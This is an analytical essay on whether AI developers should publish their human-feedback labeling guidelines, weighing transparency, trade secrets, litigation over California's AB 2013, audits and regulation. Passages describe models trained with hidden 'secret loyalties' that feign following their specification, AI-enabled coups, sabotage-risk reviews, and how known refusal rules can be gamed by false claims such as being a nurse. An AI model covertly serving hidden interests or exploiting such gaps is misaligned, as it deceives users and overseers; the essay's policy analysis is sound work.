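A developer could train a model to serve the company's owner at the users' expense, and would then have reason to hide the instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They worry that a company executive or a head of state could use AI systems far more capable than today's to seize power. One way would be to give a model "secret loyalties", so that it appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of a few people. They argue that transparency helps because it lets more people notice the danger and intervene.

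They recommend that developers always share a model's specification with its users, so that users can avoid systems that act against their interests. For high-stakes uses such as military operations and AI research, they would have developers give the full specification to several outside parties and publish a redacted version. Independent auditors would need enough access to check that the redactions were appropriate. They also want developers to publish evidence of how well models follow their specifications.

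The same reasoning applies to labeling guidelines and to less dramatic abuses. Suppose a company's owner wants its chatbot to speak well of his other businesses. If he uses human feedback to train it, someone has to write that preference into a guideline or rubric, and labelers or graders have to apply it. If the company publishes all its guidelines, he must either do this openly or keep a secret set. If he kept a secret set, project managers and labelers would know that the published guidelines were incomplete, and any of them could reveal that.

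Published guidelines would also let outsiders check promises developers have already made. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that it aims to optimize answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An instruction to labelers to prefer answers that keep people chatting would be strong evidence that the company had broken this promise. The model's answers would be weaker evidence, because labelers who happened to like long conversations might also produce a chatty model.

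Someone who deliberately abuses power can leave the incriminating part out of the published guidelines. Chan thinks a published specification is unlikely to reveal secret loyalties, so a model could follow it perfectly and still have them. Labeling is also not the only way to change a model's behavior. Chan cites the frequent antisemitic comments that xAI's chatbot Grok made in July 2025 after an unauthorized change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Public labeling guidelines would not have revealed that change.

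Davidson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. A developer could train a model to appear to follow its specification while hiding a loyalty to someone else. In one of their scenarios, a chief executive has replaced the company's employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. No other person would know, so there would be no labelers to blow the whistle and perhaps no guidelines to publish. Their main way of detecting such loyalties is an audit of the model's internals and training data, and ideally of the training code and its revision history. Public guidelines would offer more protection against favoritism that many people have to help train than against a plot by one executive.

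### Results that other researchers can't interpret

Researchers who study training on human feedback can't properly check or compare results when companies withhold the details. Casper and colleagues write that "some level of disclosure is a precondition" for judging whether this kind of training is a viable route to safe AI. They argue that disclosure would also give companies better incentives and let outside researchers contribute.

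"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" lists details that companies should disclose to "the public and/or auditors" when they train models for high-stakes or safety-critical uses. For human feedback, these include how the company selected and trained labelers, chose the examples, and checked quality and consistency, as well as what form the judgments took. For the reward model, they include how training handled disagreement between labelers and the results of tests on the model. Each item relates to a risk. For example, how a company chose its labelers might reveal that they were unrepresentative or unable to judge the answers.

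The list doesn't mention labeling instructions as a separate item, although an account of how the company trained its labelers might include them. The ibuprofen example shows why they matter. Under guideline A, 80% of labelers prefer the answer that gives the dose. Two labelers chosen at random agree when both prefer that answer or both prefer the referral, so the expected rate of agreement is

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$$

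A guideline that led 80% of labelers to prefer the referral would produce the same rate. If a company reported 68% agreement, as the list suggests, readers still wouldn't know which answer the labelers had favored, or whether the disagreement came from careless work, a vague instruction or a real dispute among doctors. If the company also published the instruction, they would at least know which answer the labelers were supposed to choose and how much room the wording left for judgment.

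Comparisons between companies have the same problem. If one developer's model is more cautious than another's, the cause could be the training method or the instructions to labelers. Researchers would need access to the instructions to test this by holding them constant.

Lambert encountered a related obstacle at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* describes how his team bought human feedback data to reproduce ChatGPT-style training in the open. Negotiations with vendors and legal discussions delayed or prevented the release of several datasets that the team had intended to publish. He likens it to buying a sandwich from a shop that then decides whether you may eat it. His complaint concerns the data, but even a complete dataset of this kind would not include the labeling instructions.

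Written instructions can also mislead researchers about what labelers did. Dias found that Brazilian workers who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen had about 90 seconds and earned roughly $0.10 for each one. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, they often asked ChatGPT to help classify the material. Someone who read only the official instructions would have assumed that the judgments were human. This matters because human and AI judgments can differ widely. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which they disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. Checking posts differs from rating a chatbot's answers, but labelers in both jobs can be short of time.

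Guidelines alone would not let anyone repeat an experiment, because researchers would also need the prompts, the original model and a comparable group of labelers. But guidelines are far easier to share than tens of thousands of expert judgments, and other researchers do use them, as Lambert did with OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions.

### How much each advocate wants published

Lambert ranked a specification very high among the things developers could realistically disclose about this kind of training. He was less hopeful about other materials. In his response to the first Model Spec, he wrote that contracts with vendors often restrict preference data, and that releasing a reward model would bring more risk and complexity than benefit because few researchers know how to study one. He favors requiring developers to publish specifications, partly because this would reveal few trade secrets.

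Kokotajlo has pressed OpenAI about its public Model Spec, objecting that it could leave out details of the real one, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to publish the whole document, or to justify any gaps and confine them to particular sections. An OpenAI researcher told him that the public text was the full final version, that the missing details were adjustments for particular models during training, and that OpenAI would add them in time. Neither writer was asking for labeling guidelines, though some of those adjustments could conceivably appear in them. The researcher's assurance was informal, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

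Other calls for transparency concern different documents. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposes requiring disclosure of system cards and of frameworks for managing serious risks. Dias wants companies to be open about their supply chains, mainly for the sake of workers and public accountability. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues for opening all of AI companies' research, because this would make rules for AI much easier to work out and enforce. That would presumably include labeling guidelines, but the post focuses on the danger of losing control of AI.

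| What a developer could publish | What the ibuprofen user might learn | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The general approach to medical questions | Lambert; Ball and Kokotajlo; Davidson and colleagues |
| Evidence that the model follows its specification | How often the model departs from that approach | Chan; Davidson and colleagues |
| The full labeling guidelines | Whether the developer told labelers to favor the leaflet's dose | None of these writers specifically; Stanford's transparency index gives a point for disclosing instructions, even in summary |
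| Rubrics | How many points an answer gained or lost for stating the dose | None of these writers specifically |
| A change log for the guidelines | When the developer changed its rule | None of these writers specifically |
| How the developer chose and trained labelers | Whether pharmacists or generalists judged the answers | Casper and colleagues, for the public or auditors |

How much a developer would need to publish depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a particular answer was intended needs the guideline for that subject and its change log, because guidelines change during a project. A patients' group that objects to a rule needs its wording, its priority relative to other rules, and the reasons for it. To guard against hidden favoritism, the company would have to publish the complete set or let an independent party check whatever it leaves out, since a dishonest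 owner would omit the very instruction that created the favoritism. Researchers need the exact text and the labelers' qualifications. A paraphrase like the one Writer gave Stanford, which lists criteria without ranking them, would be little use for any of these purposes.

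## The case for keeping the guidelines confidential

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, dataset construction and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Most arguments for keeping labeling guidelines private also appeal to competition or safety. Developers rarely defend the secrecy of guidelines in particular, so the best statements of their case are about related material, especially training data. But several companies, including OpenAI, have published documents much like labeling guidelines, so some of the predictions behind these arguments can be checked.

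### What a rival could copy

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets out the commercial argument at length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The motion asked a federal court to suspend AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that companies are unlikely to invest in new products if they can't protect the methods behind them, and that rivals who knew the sources and sizes of its datasets could see what they lacked and acquire it. It also argues that the way it cleans its data is worth hiding, because it shows which data the company thinks improve a model most.

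The motion doesn't mention labeling guidelines, although xAI notes that the later stages of training use smaller, better datasets that people have to label and curate. The argument applies to guidelines at least as well. A rival who learns that xAI has licensed a dataset still has to license it too, but one who obtains a cardiology rubric can give it to a machine grader immediately. The main expense was paying cardiologists to debate what a good answer contains, and the rubric records what they decided.

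Vendors also guard their know-how. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee whom Mercor had hired, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. Mercor replied that it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. The allegations concern strategies for winning and keeping customers, not guidelines, so the case is better evidence of fierce competition between vendors than of the value of guidelines.

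Trade-secret law also gives companies a reason to keep all of their guidelines confidential. According to xAI, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI says its own efforts include confidentiality agreements for all employees and access that ends when it is no longer needed for a project. A developer that let thousands of labelers discuss its guidelines freely would struggle to claim later that they were secret. This probably helps explain why nondisclosure agreements cover even the parts of the guidelines that competitors wouldn't want.

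People copy guidelines when they can, as Lambert did with OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions. The engineer Ziyou Yan had found such documents hard to write, and in March 2023 he published advice that presents Google's and Microsoft Bing's instructions for search raters as examples to follow. He points to Google's definitions of seemingly obvious words such as "query", and to a decision tree that takes Bing's raters through the same steps to the same answer.

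Lambert and Yan took mostly structure and wording, and neither Google nor OpenAI seems to have lost much by it. Google's search engine also depends on an index of the web and years of data on what users click, and a chatbot developer needs prompts, qualified labelers and a capable model as well as guidelines. A competitor that copies a detailed expert rubric has much less left to do, because the text already contains the experts' judgment. The fear of copying is therefore much more plausible for such rubrics than for a general guideline that ranks truthfulness above helpfulness.

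### The challenge to AB 2013

No court appears to have decided whether a government may force a developer to publish its labeling guidelines. The closest case is xAI's lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" that addresses twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, how large they are and whether they contain personal information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from the court's order, and labeling instructions aren't on it. For labeled data, the developer must describe "the types of labels used", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. A developer could presumably comply by writing that physicians ranked pairs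 of answers, without revealing which answers they were told to prefer.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary the next day. Its main argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that the whole value of a secret lies in keeping others out, so a law that forces its owner to publish it destroys the property altogether. It adds that consumers would gain little, because most of them care only about how well the finished product works.

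Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued mostly in generalities. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

A developer defending its guidelines would also have to specify what is secret. It could hardly claim the rule that a chatbot should ask about kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen, since pharmacists already know to ask. It might have a stronger claim to the complete set of rules and their order of priority, because courts have recognized that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

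LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, points out that a takings claim also depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released before the legislature passed it, which could help xAI. A law that applied only to guidelines written after its passage would avoid that weakness.

xAI's second argument is that the law compels it to speak. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help people choose between products. He saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. He still thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this part of the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy records, since further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it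 needs to.

A law on labeling guidelines could run into more trouble here. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on a state law that made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies. The court applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and xAI relies on that decision. A guideline on how a chatbot should discuss abortion resembles a moderation policy much more than a list of data sources does. A guideline on ibuprofen doses is closer to ordinary product information, so a law limited to guidelines on medical or financial answers might survive even if a general one did not.

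xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups compares the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers need not hand over datasets or source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, also took California's side. Its page on the case, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

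The comparison with ingredients can also support confidentiality. In 2002, another federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, because publication would have helped competitors copy the recipes. xAI cites that case too. A high-level summary of training data reveals much less than a brand's ingredient list, but a complete labeling guideline might reveal nearly as much.

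The judges appeared skeptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18, 2026 (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own summaries under AB 2013. This makes it harder to believe that publishing any summary would ruin a developer, though the two companies may have written theirs so that rivals learned nothing. xAI also objects that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and says that reports by outside certifiers who test models would be more useful to consumers. Both points are at least as consistent with a compromise, such as confidential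 access, as with complete secrecy.

### Search marketers and Google's rater guidelines

Google has been publishing instructions like these the longest. It pays thousands of outside raters to judge search results using a written guideline. After several versions leaked, Google released a 43-page abridged version in 2013 and the full 160-page text in November 2015. The September 2025 edition is 182 pages long.

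The danger was that website owners would use Google's rater guidelines to push poor pages up the search results. Google tells raters to consider a page's expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which marketers shortened to E-A-T and soon treated as instructions for ranking higher. Agencies sold E-A-T audits and advised clients to add author biographies, credentials and contact details. Some of these changes made websites more informative, but others were pretense, and in its 2025 guidelines Google warns raters about invented author profiles with AI-generated pictures.

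It is harder to tell whether publishing the guideline made search results worse. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) followed the results for 7,392 product-review searches for a year and found that highly ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized, carry more affiliate links and show signs of lower text quality. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of publication. Bing and DuckDuckGo had similar trouble with spam, and marketers can find out what ranks well in many ways other than reading Google's guideline.

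In September 2025, the federal judge in the government's antitrust case against Google found that the company trains one of its ranking models, RankEmbed, partly on raters' scores. Google plays down the connection between ratings and rankings, saying that the scores don't directly affect where a page appears and comparing them to the feedback cards that diners fill in at a restaurant. Its statement can still be true of any single page, since a low score doesn't push that page down. But the scores shape the system that ranks all pages, much as labelers' choices shape a reward model.

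Search rating and AI labeling differ more in their incentives than in their technology. Search raters judge websites, whose owners can earn more by looking good to them. Labelers judge the developer's own model, so no comparable industry depends on scoring well. The nearest equivalent may be companies that want chatbots to recommend their products. They would be very interested in a guideline that told labelers which sources a model should trust on mattresses or mortgages, and would probably treat it as marketers treated E-A-T. They would find very little to exploit in a guideline on whether to state the dose of ibuprofen.

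### Where refusals begin

Safety guidelines can also be useful to people who want to get around them. To teach a model when to refuse, a developer has to tell labelers which requests are allowed, and someone who knows the exact limits can write requests that fall just within them.

How much confidentiality helps depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a guideline has labelers favor an answer that gives hospital doses of a strong painkiller if the user says she is a nurse. The model can't verify that claim, so anyone who has read the rule could get the doses by making it. A rule that the model must never help anyone make a nerve agent works just as well when published. The most dangerous guidelines to publish may be those that explain which details would actually help someone make a weapon and which are harmless, because a weapon maker could use them to learn what matters. Even a strong advocate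 of publication could reasonably leave those pages out.

Facebook faced a similar worry about its moderation rules. In May 2017, the *Guardian* published material from more than 100 internal training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. In April 2018, Facebook released a public version, about 27 pages long, of the guidelines its moderators used. Monika Bickert, who oversaw the policies, acknowledged that terrorists and hate groups might use the published rules to find workarounds, but thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risk.

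No surge of abuse clearly traceable to the document seems to have followed its publication. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020 and 3 a year later. These figures can't settle whether publication led to more abuse, because Facebook produced them itself, improved its automatic detection in the same period, and published the first of them more than two years after the guidelines, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

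Facebook had also kept many of its rules internal. In December 2018, the *New York Times* reported on more than 1,400 pages of them, which an employee had given the newspaper. They included slides and spreadsheets that applied the general policies to particular countries and groups. Facebook therefore tested only the release of a fairly detailed summary, and the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had published the spreadsheets.

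People who want to defeat a chatbot's refusals arguably need written rules even less than Facebook's trolls did, because they can rephrase a request hundreds of times in private and see at once what works. Users were already sharing prompts that got around ChatGPT's refusals in December 2022, within weeks of its launch and before OpenAI had published any of its guidelines for the product. Published guidelines would still save such people some time. The worst information someone could get from a model is more dangerous than most Facebook posts, so a developer might sensibly worry about even a small amount of help.

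### Unreleased products and known weaknesses

A guideline can also reveal what a developer is working on. If a company starts asking labelers to judge spoken conversations in Hindi, its rivals can guess what it plans to launch. If it asks them to write difficult questions about tax law, it has probably noticed that its model handles the subject badly.

An accidental disclosure by Scale AI supports this claim better than any deliberate publication does. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link. Manuals that Google had marked confidential listed problems with Bard, its chatbot at the time, such as difficulty with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for improving it. Other files described an xAI project, code-named Xylophone, to make its model better at conversation.

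Rivals would have liked to read these documents while Google and xAI were still using them. But by the time the report appeared, Google had long since renamed Bard and replaced the model behind it, and a list of that model's faults was mainly of historical interest. Such information becomes less commercially sensitive with each new model, so a developer could avoid most of the harm by publishing each guideline some months after the model's release. However, a user who objected to an answer might then have to wait months to learn what the developer had asked for, and a newer guideline might be in force by then.

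### Spoiled tests

Publication can spoil rubrics in a way that it doesn't spoil ordinary guidelines, because developers use rubrics to test models as well as to train them. A test loses its value once the answers are in the training data. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers collect text from the web, where a published test soon spreads.

The effect can be large even when only part of the test leaks. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a model would really earn 40% of the points on a medical test, but has memorized perfect answers to a fifth of the questions. Its score would be

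$$0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.4=0.52$$

so it would look as though it had improved by 12 points without having learned any medicine.

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured something like this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote roughly 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular public test and gave many models both the new problems and the public ones. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the public ones. The best models of the time showed little sign of this. Scale has a commercial interest in the finding, since it runs rankings based on private tests, but others can easily repeat the method.

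OpenAI accepted this risk in May 2025 when it published HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 conversations, for a total of 48,562 criteria. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. Some criteria settle the same questions as a confidential medical guideline, such as when to send the user to an emergency room.

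Scores have risen quickly. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the best model scored 32% at launch, and three months later OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5. Better medical answers could explain the rise, as could training on the published rubrics or similar ones. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but testers could do so with a second, unpublished set of rubrics, as Scale did with arithmetic.

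HealthBench also bears on the fear of copying, because OpenAI gave its competitors tens of thousands of criteria that it had presumably paid physicians a good deal to write. It evidently thought a common standard for medical answers was worth more than keeping the criteria to itself. But HealthBench is a test, and OpenAI could still keep its training rubrics private. The risk of spoiling a test is a good reason to withhold rubrics that a developer still uses for evaluation, but a poor reason to withhold rubrics used only for training, which have already served their purpose by the time the model is released.

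### Quotation out of context, and writing less down

Guidelines contain many awkward examples because easy cases don't need explaining, so a journalist can make a cautious company look reckless by quoting one sentence from 200 pages. When Reuters reported on Meta's leaked chatbot standards, Meta said the examples in question were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them. According to the document, the answers it allowed were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, but a headline can easily omit that qualification.

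More context would not have excused Meta's standards, which permitted romantic conversations with children. Reuters reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. If the examples were mistakes, internal reviewers missed them, and Meta removed them only after a reporter asked about them. The InstructGPT excerpt better illustrates the danger of reading guidelines out of context, because it is easy to mistake for the training rules, and publishing more of the instructions would have prevented that confusion.

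Publishing a short extract worked better for OpenAI. In December 2022, users circulated ChatGPT's refusal to write an argument in favor of fossil fuels, and some suspected that it had been given a political instruction. In February 2023, OpenAI published three pages of its July 2022 guidelines for reviewers, covering political and controversial topics. OpenAI had used the same request as an example in those pages and told reviewers that the model should write the argument without adding qualifiers, so the refusal was evidently a fault in the model.

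The extract made one specific accusation much harder to sustain, though complaints about political bias continued. It is the published precedent most like the guidelines that developers now keep private, because reviewers used it to shape a commercial chatbot. It is also the shortest, and OpenAI chose which pages to release. A company would naturally pick pages that make it look good, so the episode doesn't show that a complete guideline would have been as harmless.

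The last objection is that developers who had to publish their guidelines would put less in them. Staff might explain the sensitive rules in calls with the vendor, or replace a frank example with a vague principle. xAI similarly warns that developers unsure of what AB 2013 requires might drop datasets that California could consider biased. Companies do respond to scrutiny this way. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, the judge remarked on "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail".

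Yet the same company's rater guidelines grew longer after it published them. An executive can often make a decision in conversation instead of by email, but thousands of labelers in different countries can't apply a rule consistently unless someone writes it down, and a developer that kept its rules vague would get inconsistent labels. Publication would be more likely to discourage a developer from writing down the reasons for its rules, because labelers can often apply a rule without knowing the reason. A developer could tell them to favor the pharmacist referral over the ibuprofen dose and never write down that its lawyers had asked for it.

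## The case for showing the guidelines only to auditors and regulators

A financial auditor reads a company's contracts and bank statements under a duty of confidentiality, then publishes an opinion on its accounts. Investors rely on that opinion without seeing the records. Confidential access would apply the same arrangement to labeling guidelines. Independent auditors or regulators would read the guidelines, agree not to publish them, and report only their conclusions, such as whether a guideline contradicts the developer's published specification. Rivals could not copy the rubrics, and marketers would not learn which sources a developer wants its model to trust.

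### What documents add to testing

Most outside tests of commercial models have relied on black-box access, in which the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a serious audit needs more than this. An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's weights and internal computations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as methods, code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Labeling guidelines fit this definition because they document the training method, although the definition doesn't name them.

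Such documents help auditors design better tests, notice likely problems and trace faults to their source. An auditor who had read guideline B, which leaves dosing to a professional, would know that the ibuprofen referral was deliberate and could check whether the model had become equally reluctant to discuss bandages. Casper and colleagues add that documentation can show why a developer chose one design over another, and that developers may take fewer risks if they have to show auditors this documentation.

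Proponents of outside audits also respond to the worry about leaks. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and sign contracts that penalize disclosure. Proponents add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. With labeling guidelines, auditors compare even more favorably, because many labelers have already read parts of them. However, an auditor who had read every guideline at two competing companies would know far more than any labeler.

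Documents can't replace tests of the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because a model's outputs are direct evidence about the system. Neither OpenAI's instruction to reward epistemic humility nor InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin would have revealed the other.

### How much an audit could establish

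Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of leading AI companies (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues 2026), argues that publication alone can't give the public well-founded trust in AI companies, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Dean Ball, who called for published specifications in 2024, is among the contributors, though the paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Published specifications and confidential audits are compatible, since a developer can publish a specification and let auditors check it against its confidential labeling guidelines.

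The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and accepts most of what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. An auditor at this level might notice a glaring conflict between the Model Spec and the guidelines the company provided, but would be unlikely to discover that the company had withheld a guideline.

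At level 2, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, which costs perhaps $1 million or more. In the areas they examine, they can find where practice departs from stated policy. For guidelines, that would mean comparing the text with the labels. They still assume that those areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At level 3, auditors no longer take most of this on trust. They stay for years, can examine any process and interview any relevant employee, and have access to the training data. At level 4, they could detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company. Levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year, and according to the paper, neither is feasible yet. It recommends level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

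These audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as dependence on chatbots. If a guideline required labelers to favor the owner's other businesses, the resulting behavior would be intended and might not fall under any of those headings. An auditor hired to verify safety claims could read the guideline and have no duty to report it. The four arguments for publication would carry over to audits only if the auditor's terms also required checking whether the guidelines conflict with anything the developer has told its users.

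### What EU and US rules already reach

Several laws may already give officials a route to the guidelines, and the EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how they obtained and selected the training data. For the most powerful models, developers must also describe in detail how they adapted the model, including through alignment and fine-tuning. A developer that trains on human feedback would find it hard to explain what its model optimizes for without mentioning labelers. But it could mention them by writing "physicians ranked answers for accuracy and safety", which would describe guidelines A and B equally well.

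The European Commission can request this documentation, along with any further information it needs to check a developer's compliance. It can fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. This is probably the strongest legal route to the guidelines themselves, because officials could request them to check whether a summary was accurate. They would have to state the purpose of the request, so a complaint about one medical answer might not be enough. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so the public would normally learn the outcome but not see the documents.

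Annex IV comes closer to naming the guidelines, because it requires a description of labeling procedures where relevant. It covers high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and its duties have yet to take effect. A general chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen isn't normally high-risk.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they intend their most powerful models to behave, including which principles the models should follow, how to prioritize them and which topics to refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. This information is closer to a published specification than to labeling guidelines, and a signatory could probably provide much of it by submitting the specification it already publishes. Signatories are also expected to give outside evaluators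 appropriate access, but the Code doesn't settle what that means in practice.

In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documentation. Because the rule covers only intentional bias, a guideline for political questions would be much better evidence than a sample of answers. However, the order tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to collect basic documents, such as usage policies and model cards, and allows them to ask for more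 about training if they need it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to show those third parties any labeling guidelines. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

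| Rule | Does it reach labeling guidelines? | Who would see them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | By implication; a summary may be enough | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| AI Act, requests for information | Not named, but officials could ask for the text | The Commission, under a duty of confidentiality |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Labeling procedures named, for high-risk systems only | National authorities and, for some systems, certification bodies |
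| EU Code of Practice | Left out; asks for intended behavior | The AI Office |
| US order and OMB guidance | By implication, as other relevant documentation | The agency buying the model |
| SB 53 (California) | Left out | No one, under this law |

Making officials the only outside readers also carries a risk. An agency that dislikes how a chatbot discusses immigration, and can see the guideline behind its answers, could press the developer to change it as a condition of a contract. Voters would not see either version of the wording. Under the US order, the government is both a large customer and the judge of what counts as ideological. An independent auditor free to report such a change would provide some protection.

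### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and its position seems to have softened within days.

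Anthropic had already given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, confidential access to an unredacted report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. Another METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on five passages missing from the public report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

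On October 15, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticize those redactions in public but can't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

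It is less clear whether any of this includes instructions to labelers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. Reuters lists the exclusions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, so METR could presumably ask for the guidelines. However, METR focuses on serious risk and may have no reason to examine guidance on everyday topics such as ibuprofen.

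OpenAI has been less specific. It wants companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing begins, which leaves open whether assessors would see training instructions. It told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The White House accord that both companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

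METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, suggests what an audit of guidelines might look like to the public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster, a description that fits expert rubrics very well. METR also acknowledged that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

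### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It needs both for much of its work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

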